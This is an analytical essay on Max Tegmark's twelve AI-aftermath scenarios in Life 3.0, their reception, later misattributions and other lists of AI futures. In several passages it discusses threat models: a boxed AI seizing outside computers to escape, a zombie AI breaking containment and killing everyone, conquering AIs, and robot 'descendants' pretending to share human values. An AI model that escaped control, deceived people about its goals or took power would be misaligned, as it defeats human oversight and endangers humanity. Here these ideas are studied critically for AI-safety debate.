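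The same uncertainty makes the enslaved god scenario morally difficult. If the captive AI is conscious, it might be frustrated forever, obeying minds far less capable than its own. Tegmark says AI boxing could also be called solitary confinement, and reports that Nick Bostrom calls making a conscious AI suffer "mind crime."

Tegmark compares possible excuses for enslaving an AI with those that slave owners have used. One is that slaves are inferior. People often say this about animals and machines, on the grounds that they lack a soul or consciousness. Another is that slaves are better off enslaved, as the nineteenth-century American politician John C. Calhoun said of enslaved Africans. Aristotle said something similar about tame animals. A third is that slaves can't suffer. Tegmark takes this more seriously for machines than for animals, because possible artificial minds vary much more than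 human ones and we can't assume that an AI has feelings like ours.

An AI might be programmed to enjoy serving people, or it might have no emotions at all. The AI researcher Jeff Hawkins argues in *On Intelligence* that the first machines with superhuman intelligence will lack emotions by default, since they will be simpler and cheaper to build that way. But Tegmark also considers the possibility that any highly intelligent system with a goal will represent it as a set of preferences, and that these will give its existence value and meaning. In that case, engineers couldn't remove everything that matters to the AI without also removing its ability to pursue goals.

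One proposed remedy is to give the AI a pleasant life in captivity. It could create a rich virtual world for itself and use a modest part of its computing power to work for humans. But it could improve that world by seizing more computers outside, which gives it a reason to escape.

**The zombie solution** goes further than removing emotions, because an AI without emotions might still have other experiences. In Tegmark's account, scientists would first have to find out which properties an information-processing system needs to have subjective experiences. Governments could then ban building any system with these properties, and people could use an enslaved AI with a clear conscience, provided that a superintelligence can work without consciousness. As Smolin explains, Tegmark calls the question of which physical properties distinguish conscious systems from unconscious ones the "pretty hard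 problem". If scientists answered it wrongly, people might cause suffering on a huge scale while believing that nobody was being hurt.

Tegmark's main objection is that a zombie AI that escaped containment and killed everyone could leave a universe with no conscious experience in it, which he says is arguably the worst scenario imaginable. He believes consciousness gives the universe its meaning, and that galaxies are beautiful only because someone sees them. In his view, even if a civilization of zombies filled the cosmos with impressive buildings, they would all be a waste of space.

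The case for a zombie AI therefore depends on how likely it is to escape. Its lack of consciousness removes the risk that it suffers in confinement, but if it escapes and replaces humanity, that lack also removes whatever value its civilization might have had. Tegmark thinks that keeping a superintelligence confined would be very hard, so by his own standards the zombie solution looks like a bad choice. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering could disagree. Tegmark's example of an uploaded person tortured more intensely and for longer than any biological body could endure suggests that some conscious universes might be worse than one without consciousness.

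### Twenty possible patterns

Six independent yes-or-no answers would give 2^6 = 64 patterns, but many of these make no sense. If humans exist, consciousness exists too, so only superintelligence, control, safety and happiness can vary, which gives 2^4 = 16 patterns. If humans don't exist, only superintelligence and consciousness can vary, which gives another 2^2 = 4, for a total of 20. Tegmark does not make this calculation himself.

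Placing Tegmark's scenarios in these patterns means turning every "partly" into a yes or a no. In the table below, humans count as in control unless an AI is free to overrule them on most matters. They count as safe or happy if the scenario secures safety or happiness for most of them. The dictator's subjects count as happy because Tegmark says most find their lives fulfilling. Humans in the libertarian utopia do not, because nothing protects them from misery. Humans in the reversion scenario also count as not happy, because nothing in the text supports a yes.

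| Superintelligence | Control | Safety | Happiness | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Benevolent dictator, protector god |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Gatekeeper, enslaved god |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Zookeeper |
| Yes | No | No | No | Libertarian utopia |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Egalitarian utopia |
| No | Yes | No | No | 1984, reversion |

The nine scenarios with humans fall into six of the 16 patterns. Conquerors and descendants add one pattern if they have the same answer on consciousness and two if they don't. Self-destruction adds one more, so the twelve scenarios cover eight or nine of the 20 patterns.

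The most interesting combination missing from the table is superintelligence with humans who are in control, safe and happy, which is probably what many readers would like. Tegmark introduces the enslaved god scenario by asking whether people could combine the most attractive features of the earlier scenarios in this way. An enslaved god could make this possible if its controllers were wise and stayed wise, and a well-governed society under a gatekeeper might achieve it too, but neither arrangement guarantees it.

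The table also has no scenario in which humans have lost control and no superintelligence exists. Something else would have to rule them, such as a less capable AI or a system that no one can influence any longer. The state in 1984 may be an example, and that scenario would belong here if control required the power to change the rules.

Yes-or-no answers are too crude to separate some of the scenarios. The benevolent dictator and the protector god get identical answers, even though people know about the dictator but not the god. Allowing "partly" as a third answer for control, safety and happiness raises the number of patterns with humans to 2 × 3^3 = 54, or 58 in all. The inferred answers then separate all nine scenarios with humans, though sometimes by only one property. The gatekeeper and the protector god, for example, differ only on happiness. Conquerors and descendants still share a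 pattern, since there are no humans left to be partly safe or partly happy.

### Conquerors and descendants

If, as Tegmark argues, the descendants and conquerors scenarios differ in the long run only in how the last humans were treated, the table can't show the difference, because it describes the world after those humans are gone. If the scores were based on the lives of the last generations instead, descendants would get a "yes" for safety and happiness, and conquerors would get a "no" for both.

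That difference matters a great deal to the people involved, but it may not be the only one. If the robot children really adopt human values, they could build a civilization that their human parents would have admired, while an AI that wants paper clips would build factories to make them. Tegmark's claim is most convincing if the children are deceiving us. He also says that the conquerors might create a sophisticated and worthy civilization. So a violent takeover could in principle have a better long-term result than a gentle one, though the killing would still be a terrible wrong.

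Good successors differ from bad ones in what they value and whether they experience anything, and the last humans would find it hard to check either. The robots would already be putting on an act of some kind, since they might have to slow their thinking a billionfold to talk with people. Tegmark also expects some critics to say that AIs can't be our descendants because they aren't conscious. If those critics are right, both scenarios could end in the empty universe he fears most, and in the descendants scenario the last humans would die happy, not knowing that this would happen.

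### Questions without a column

The table has a column for each of Tegmark's opening questions about superintelligence, human survival and control, and one that partly covers his question about consciousness. It also has a column for safety, though he asks no separate question about it.

No column in the table properly matches Tegmark's question about whether to maximize positive experiences or minimize suffering. The happiness column covers only humans and doesn't show how the worst-off among them fare. It could therefore miss extreme suffering among a minority, or among animals and conscious machines, in a world where most people are happy. The two aims can conflict even for humans, as in the protector god scenario, where the AI allows some preventable suffering to make people happier overall.

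The table also has no column for the spread of life into space. Such a column could mislead on its own, because some of the worst outcomes would score well. A paper-clip maximizer expands rapidly into space, and the AI in the alien radio message spreads at the speed of light.

Tegmark's table has no column for an AI's purpose. This omission matters most for the extinction scenarios, because two superintelligences could have identical rows even if one explores the universe and the other fills it with paper clips.

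## How the book and its scenarios were received

Reviewers mostly welcomed *Life 3.0* as an introduction to the debate over advanced AI. Their most common complaint was that too much of the book is speculation, and some of their sharpest remarks were about the scenarios.

Penguin Random House, the book's publisher, quotes favorable extracts from reviews in *Nature* and *Science*. In *Nature*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell called the book "far from the last word on AI and the future" but a fascinating glimpse of the thinking required. In *Science*, Haym Hirsh found it original and highly readable, and pointed to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for a more detailed analysis of how today's AI might lead to AGI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari's review in the *Guardian* ran under the headline "we are ignoring the AI apocalypse."

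In *When Machines Run Amok*, a review for the *Wall Street Journal*, Rose (2017) praised Tegmark's explanation of how a circuit or a brain can produce thought. He warned that many computer scientists fiercely resist the idea of a superintelligence running amok, but thought the idea had gained credence, partly thanks to Tegmark. The Kirkus Reviews critic called the book "expert but often wildly speculative" and thought its answers to mass unemployment were a stretch. That review overstates Tegmark's certainty by saying flatly that superhuman AGI "will happen." Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, found Tegmark's case for extreme care persuasive.

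Leonardo Impett was much harsher in *Prometheus Wired*, an essay for the *New Left Review*. He complained that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, let alone their role in global capitalism. The complaint about capitalism is weaker against chapter 5, where the libertarian and egalitarian utopias are both about who owns what. Impett also rejected Tegmark's argument that, because any universal computer can run the same computation, intelligence needs an internet connection but no body. He replied that universality has nothing to do with bodies, and that many researchers doubt a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. He is right about the logic, but language models have since learned a great deal from text, which makes that doubt harder to sustain.

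The book spent two weeks on the *New York Times* general bestseller list, and Barack Obama named it one of his favorite books of 2018. Its endorsers include Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark.

### Judgments of the scenarios

The science writer Brian Clegg gave the book three stars. He thought the opening story about the Omega Team worked very well, but he found the long list of scenarios "dull reading" and wanted the book cut by half. He wrote that futurology is a bit like hearing about someone else's dream. Dan Falk was kinder in his Undark review, *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*. He mentioned the "handy table" of scenarios and recommended the book.

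Clegg also found Tegmark's predictions frustratingly specific, while Tegmark worried that many of the scenarios lack detail. Both have a point. In the reversion scenario, for example, Tegmark specifies the size of the surviving population and the tools it farms with, but doesn't say whether anyone there is happy.

Rose objected that Tegmark neither refutes nor champions most of these futures, which made the exercise seem "divorced from reality." This criticism is half right, since Tegmark doesn't pick a winner or say which scenarios are likely, but he does raise objections to all of them, some severe. Smolin noticed the same gap and suggested that it exists because simple formulas don't apply to most of the scenarios. Nuclear war is an exception, because Tegmark can calculate its risk over 10,000 years by assuming a yearly probability. Leaving the other numbers out is more honest than inventing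 them, though it doesn't help readers decide which scenarios to prepare for.

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the premise behind many of the scenarios in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias ("foom" is slang for a fast intelligence explosion). As Hanson reads the book, Tegmark expects someone to find a fairly simple design that gives a computer general intelligence, which it can then use to learn any particular skill with modest data and hardware. Hanson objects that people mostly learn specific skills, and that students struggle to apply what they heard in a lecture to a slightly different exam question. He adds that technology has tended to advance gradually, with no team very far ahead of the others.

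Hanson thought a book of 350 pages should explain at length why AI would be an exception, but he found only a few short arguments. Tegmark suspects that simpler designs than the brain exist, observes that human societies have coordinated on ever larger scales, and finds it intuitively unlikely that several superintelligences would stay in balance for millennia. He also argues that a team that grew fast enough would stay ahead. Hanson accepts this, but it doesn't show that any team is likely to find a way to grow that fast.

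These criticisms weaken the prelude more than chapter 5. The benevolent dictator, protector god and zookeeper scenarios need one AI to end up in charge, but it could take decades to get there. They still depend on the claim that power would end up in one place and stay there, and Hanson is right that this claim has little support.

Hanson also made fun of the descendants scenario, in which Tegmark asks how we could know that our robot children weren't just pretending to share our values. Hanson replied that his own children had never given him that assurance. Every generation leaves the world to successors it can't control, so it seems odd to demand guarantees only from machines. But human children inherit their parents' biology, which limits how different they can be, while a robot designed to be lovable could have almost any goal. Hanson's comparison works better for our distant descendants,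 whose values we can't predict either.

### Whether choosing is naive and control is possible

Rose understood that Tegmark wanted people to decide what future they want, and called this "quite noble, if a tad naive." Whether this is fair depends on how much that decision is supposed to achieve. Tegmark argues only that people are unlikely to get the future they want without first knowing what it is, and the Omegas in his own story take over the world without asking anyone. But if Rose meant that readers have no obvious way to get their preferences to the people building AI, Tegmark gives no good answer in chapter 5.

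The Publishers Weekly reviewer was enthusiastic about the book but thought that Tegmark's call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside his admission that controlling a superintelligence will be almost impossible.

Tegmark uses "safety" to mean both confining an AI, which he expects to fail, and making it friendly. In *Life 3.0* and his later talks, he divides the second task into getting machines to understand our goals, adopt them and retain them.

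However, Tegmark isn't confident about alignment either. In a passage Hanson quotes, he writes that we don't yet know how to build a self-improving AI that is guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals forever, "or even whether it's possible." He notes that people don't always keep their childhood goals as they grow up, and that there may be hints that more intelligence makes goals more likely to change. So a version of the reviewer's objection still applies, because aligning a superintelligence might turn out to be as hopeless as caging it.

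Tegmark can consistently support research into a problem that may have no solution, since the research might show that it has none. He doesn't recommend building the machine regardless, which would be inconsistent. He writes that before anyone develops superintelligence, researchers need to solve the alignment problem and people need to settle whose goals the AI should have. Taken literally, this means never building one if the problems can't be solved, which is close to the position he later took in public.

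### The reader survey and the TED talk

The Future of Life Institute put Tegmark's survey online on August 15, 2017, two weeks before the book came out. Respondents said when, if ever, they expected AI to outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, whether that would be good, whether they wanted superintelligence, and who should be in control if it arrived. They also said what a future civilization should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the twelve scenarios they preferred. The institute published charts of the first 14,866 people's answers.

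Tegmark described the survey results in his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. He was struck that "most people actually want us to build superintelligence." He said respondents agreed most strongly that humanity should help life spread into the cosmos. They agreed much less about who or what should be in charge, and he was amused that some chose machines alone. He said there was total disagreement about the role of humans.

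"Most people" here means most of the people who answered. A random sample of 14,866 would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but this sample wasn't random because anyone could take the survey. People who visit an AI safety organization's website or follow a link from a book about superintelligence probably differ from the public in ways that more respondents would not correct. Rose complained that the website where Tegmark invited readers to debate was full of promotional material for the book, and the survey page does end by encouraging people to order a copy.

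The scenario question had another weakness. Respondents who hadn't read chapter 5 could consult a list of short descriptions by Conn, who described the libertarian utopia as a world where everyone coexists "peacefully thanks to property rights." Conn didn't mention Tegmark's doubts about whether machines would respect those rights, so someone could easily vote for that world and then reject it after reading the chapter.

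The talk also partly answered Rose's complaint that Tegmark wouldn't champion anything. He told the audience that some of his colleagues would like an enslaved god and others would accept human extinction if the AIs were worthy descendants. He repeated the book's main objections to both, and asked whether people who don't want to go extinct should have a say. He dismissed low-tech futures as "suicide from a cosmic perspective," because natural disasters would eventually kill everyone. He then recommended friendly AI.

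Tegmark's description of what friendly AI could provide sounds a lot like the benevolent dictator scenario. People would be free to choose where to live, and the options could include pious and hedonistic societies, beaches and virtual worlds. He said this would make us "the masters of our own destiny," but didn't explain how a friendly superintelligence would avoid the surveillance and lack of purpose he had described a year earlier.

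### How the list became MIT's

In the spring of 2026 the scenarios reached a new audience, many of whom heard that they came from MIT as an institution. Blaze Media's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from 'Star Trek' utopia to human extinction* (2026), published on May 20, begins by stating that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has identified twelve possible outcomes of AI. It never mentions Tegmark, who is a professor at MIT but created the list himself.

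The most likely source of the mistake is a YouTube video called *MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI*. It came out on March 29, according to Social Discovery's *Species*, a directory entry for the channel that made it. About three weeks later, Bright Shiny Objects' *MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI* (2026), a blog post, recommended the video and attributed it to "experts from MIT." Other people who passed the scenarios on knew where they came from. Up Against Reality's *12 Ways AI Ends the Human Era* (2026), a podcast episode, credited Tegmark and linked to both the video and his book.

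Some of the written retellings may also be based on the video. Bucciarelli's *The 12 Futures of AI* (2026) credits Tegmark but begins with self-destruction, the conquerors, the enslaved god and the benevolent dictator, in that order. A list that the forum user intercst posted in May, in *MIT Professor*, opens with the same four in the same order. Tegmark puts self-destruction last, so the two lists probably have a common source. The evidence is weaker for Blaze Media's article, which has the MIT label and the right timing but presents its scenarios in a different order and includes several that are not Tegmark's.

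Blaze Media's version is a list that the television host Pat Gray read on his show. Eight of Tegmark's scenarios are recognizable in it, though the conquerors have a new name. The list replaces the enslaved god, descendants, reversion and self-destruction with a "cyborg enhancement path," a badly designed AI that breaks free and destroys civilization, a "boredom scenario" and an "oops scenario" in which people fail to control what they build. Gray's gatekeeper also controls all technology, while Tegmark's blocks only a rival superintelligence.

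In the 1984 scenario, Gray has an AI create the surveillance state, which Conn describes as human-led. A widely read online summary of the book had the same error in November 2026, and it also blamed self-destruction on a poorly designed AI. In the book, superintelligence is never built in either scenario, as the first column of the comparison table shows. These errors all obscure the option of not building superintelligence. Gray keeps only one of the four worlds without it intact in his list, the egalitarian utopia, so his audience would hardly learn that the option existed.

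The forum list gets both of those scenarios right, but it leaves out reversion and the zookeeper and adds two entries, one of which, "The Choice We Make Right Now," isn't a scenario. Another user replied that the list lacked the most likely future, in which AI becomes a valuable tool but never anything like a god, and many competing AIs hold one another back. The same objection applies to Tegmark's original list. In all four of his worlds without superintelligence, people don't build it because something stops them or they never want to, not because it proves too difficult.

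### Other lists of AI futures

Later lists do include that possibility. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, borrows its format from a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds, each based on a different answer to a central problem in computing. In "AI-Fizzle," progress in AI stalls. In "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia," AI is a tool that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, for the better in the first and for the worse in the second. Only "Singularia," where AIs act like benevolent gods toward us, and "Paperclipalypse," where they wipe us out, involve anything like superintelligence.

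Like Tegmark, Aaronson and Barak concentrate on extreme cases and assign no probabilities. They want to clarify arguments about AI risk by spelling out what each side assumes, while Tegmark wants people to choose which future they want. This makes it easier to see why people disagree about regulation, since rules against monopolies matter a great deal in Futurama and hardly at all in Paperclipalypse. Tegmark's list better distinguishes among futures that contain superintelligence. His descendants scenario has no obvious place among the five worlds, because Aaronson and Barak separate the last two by how AIs treat humans. One of their readers, Isaac Grosof, objected to this criterion, saying he cared about whether future beings, human or not, have fulfilling lives.

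The Centre for Future Generations published *The future of AI* for policymakers in July 2025. It has five scenarios that run to about 2029. They differ mainly in whether AI quickly automates AI research or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario lists its assumptions and splits into two endings. Officials can test policies against the scenarios and keep the policies that work in most of them.

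The short time span makes these scenarios easier to check. In "Plateau," progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which is not what happened. Tegmark's scenarios cover the next 10,000 years, so no event so far could refute them in this way. The longer span also helps explain why he leaves out modest AI. A plateau that lasts until 2029 is easy to imagine, but AI would remain an ordinary tool for thousands of years only if something kept it that way.

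### From relinquishment to prohibition

Tegmark wrote in 2017 that only a global totalitarian state could enforce broad relinquishment, in which humanity gives up advanced technology. Any group that kept the technology would gain an advantage, so someone would have to watch for holdouts and stop every one. He also thought relinquishment was a bad idea in itself, as his remark about cosmic suicide shows.

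Since then, his institute has campaigned for limits on AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 it went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

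That same month Tegmark's institute reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, similar to the rules for medicines. This gives a very different impression of public opinion from the 2017 survey, though the two results are compatible because people can want both superintelligence and strict rules for building it. In February 2026, Tegmark responded to an ultimatum from the US Department of War by saying that people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's internal policy. He asked lawmakers to write popular "red lines" into law.

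A prohibition on superintelligence is much narrower than broad relinquishment. It would leave people free to use AI for medicine or science, so it would avoid most of what Tegmark disliked about low-tech futures. He had also cited a precedent in his TED talk, the successful campaigns by biologists and chemists to ban biological and chemical weapons. Both sciences carried on without a world government to police them. But few people wanted those weapons for themselves, while a superintelligence could make its owner enormously rich, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger.

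Tegmark's own 1984 scenario also illustrates how much enforcement a narrow ban can need. In Conn's summary, the state bans only "certain kinds of AI research" yet watches everyone. The surveillance a real ban would need depends on what it takes to build a superintelligence. If developers need huge data centers, inspectors could monitor a limited number of sites, but if a small team like the Omegas could do it in secret, governments would have to look much more closely at what people do with their computers. Aaronson and Barak similarly write of their Paperclipalypse world that if a few billion dollars and no exotic materials were enough, perhaps only a worldwide agreement backed by military force could prevent disaster.

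The 2025 statement leaves open how governments would enforce the prohibition. Its ban is conditional, unlike the permanent one in the 1984 scenario, but the condition might take decades to meet. Meanwhile, better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed to build a superintelligence. A ban that began with inspections of a few data centers would then need to reach further into ordinary life each year, and Tegmark's 2017 argument would increasingly apply to it.
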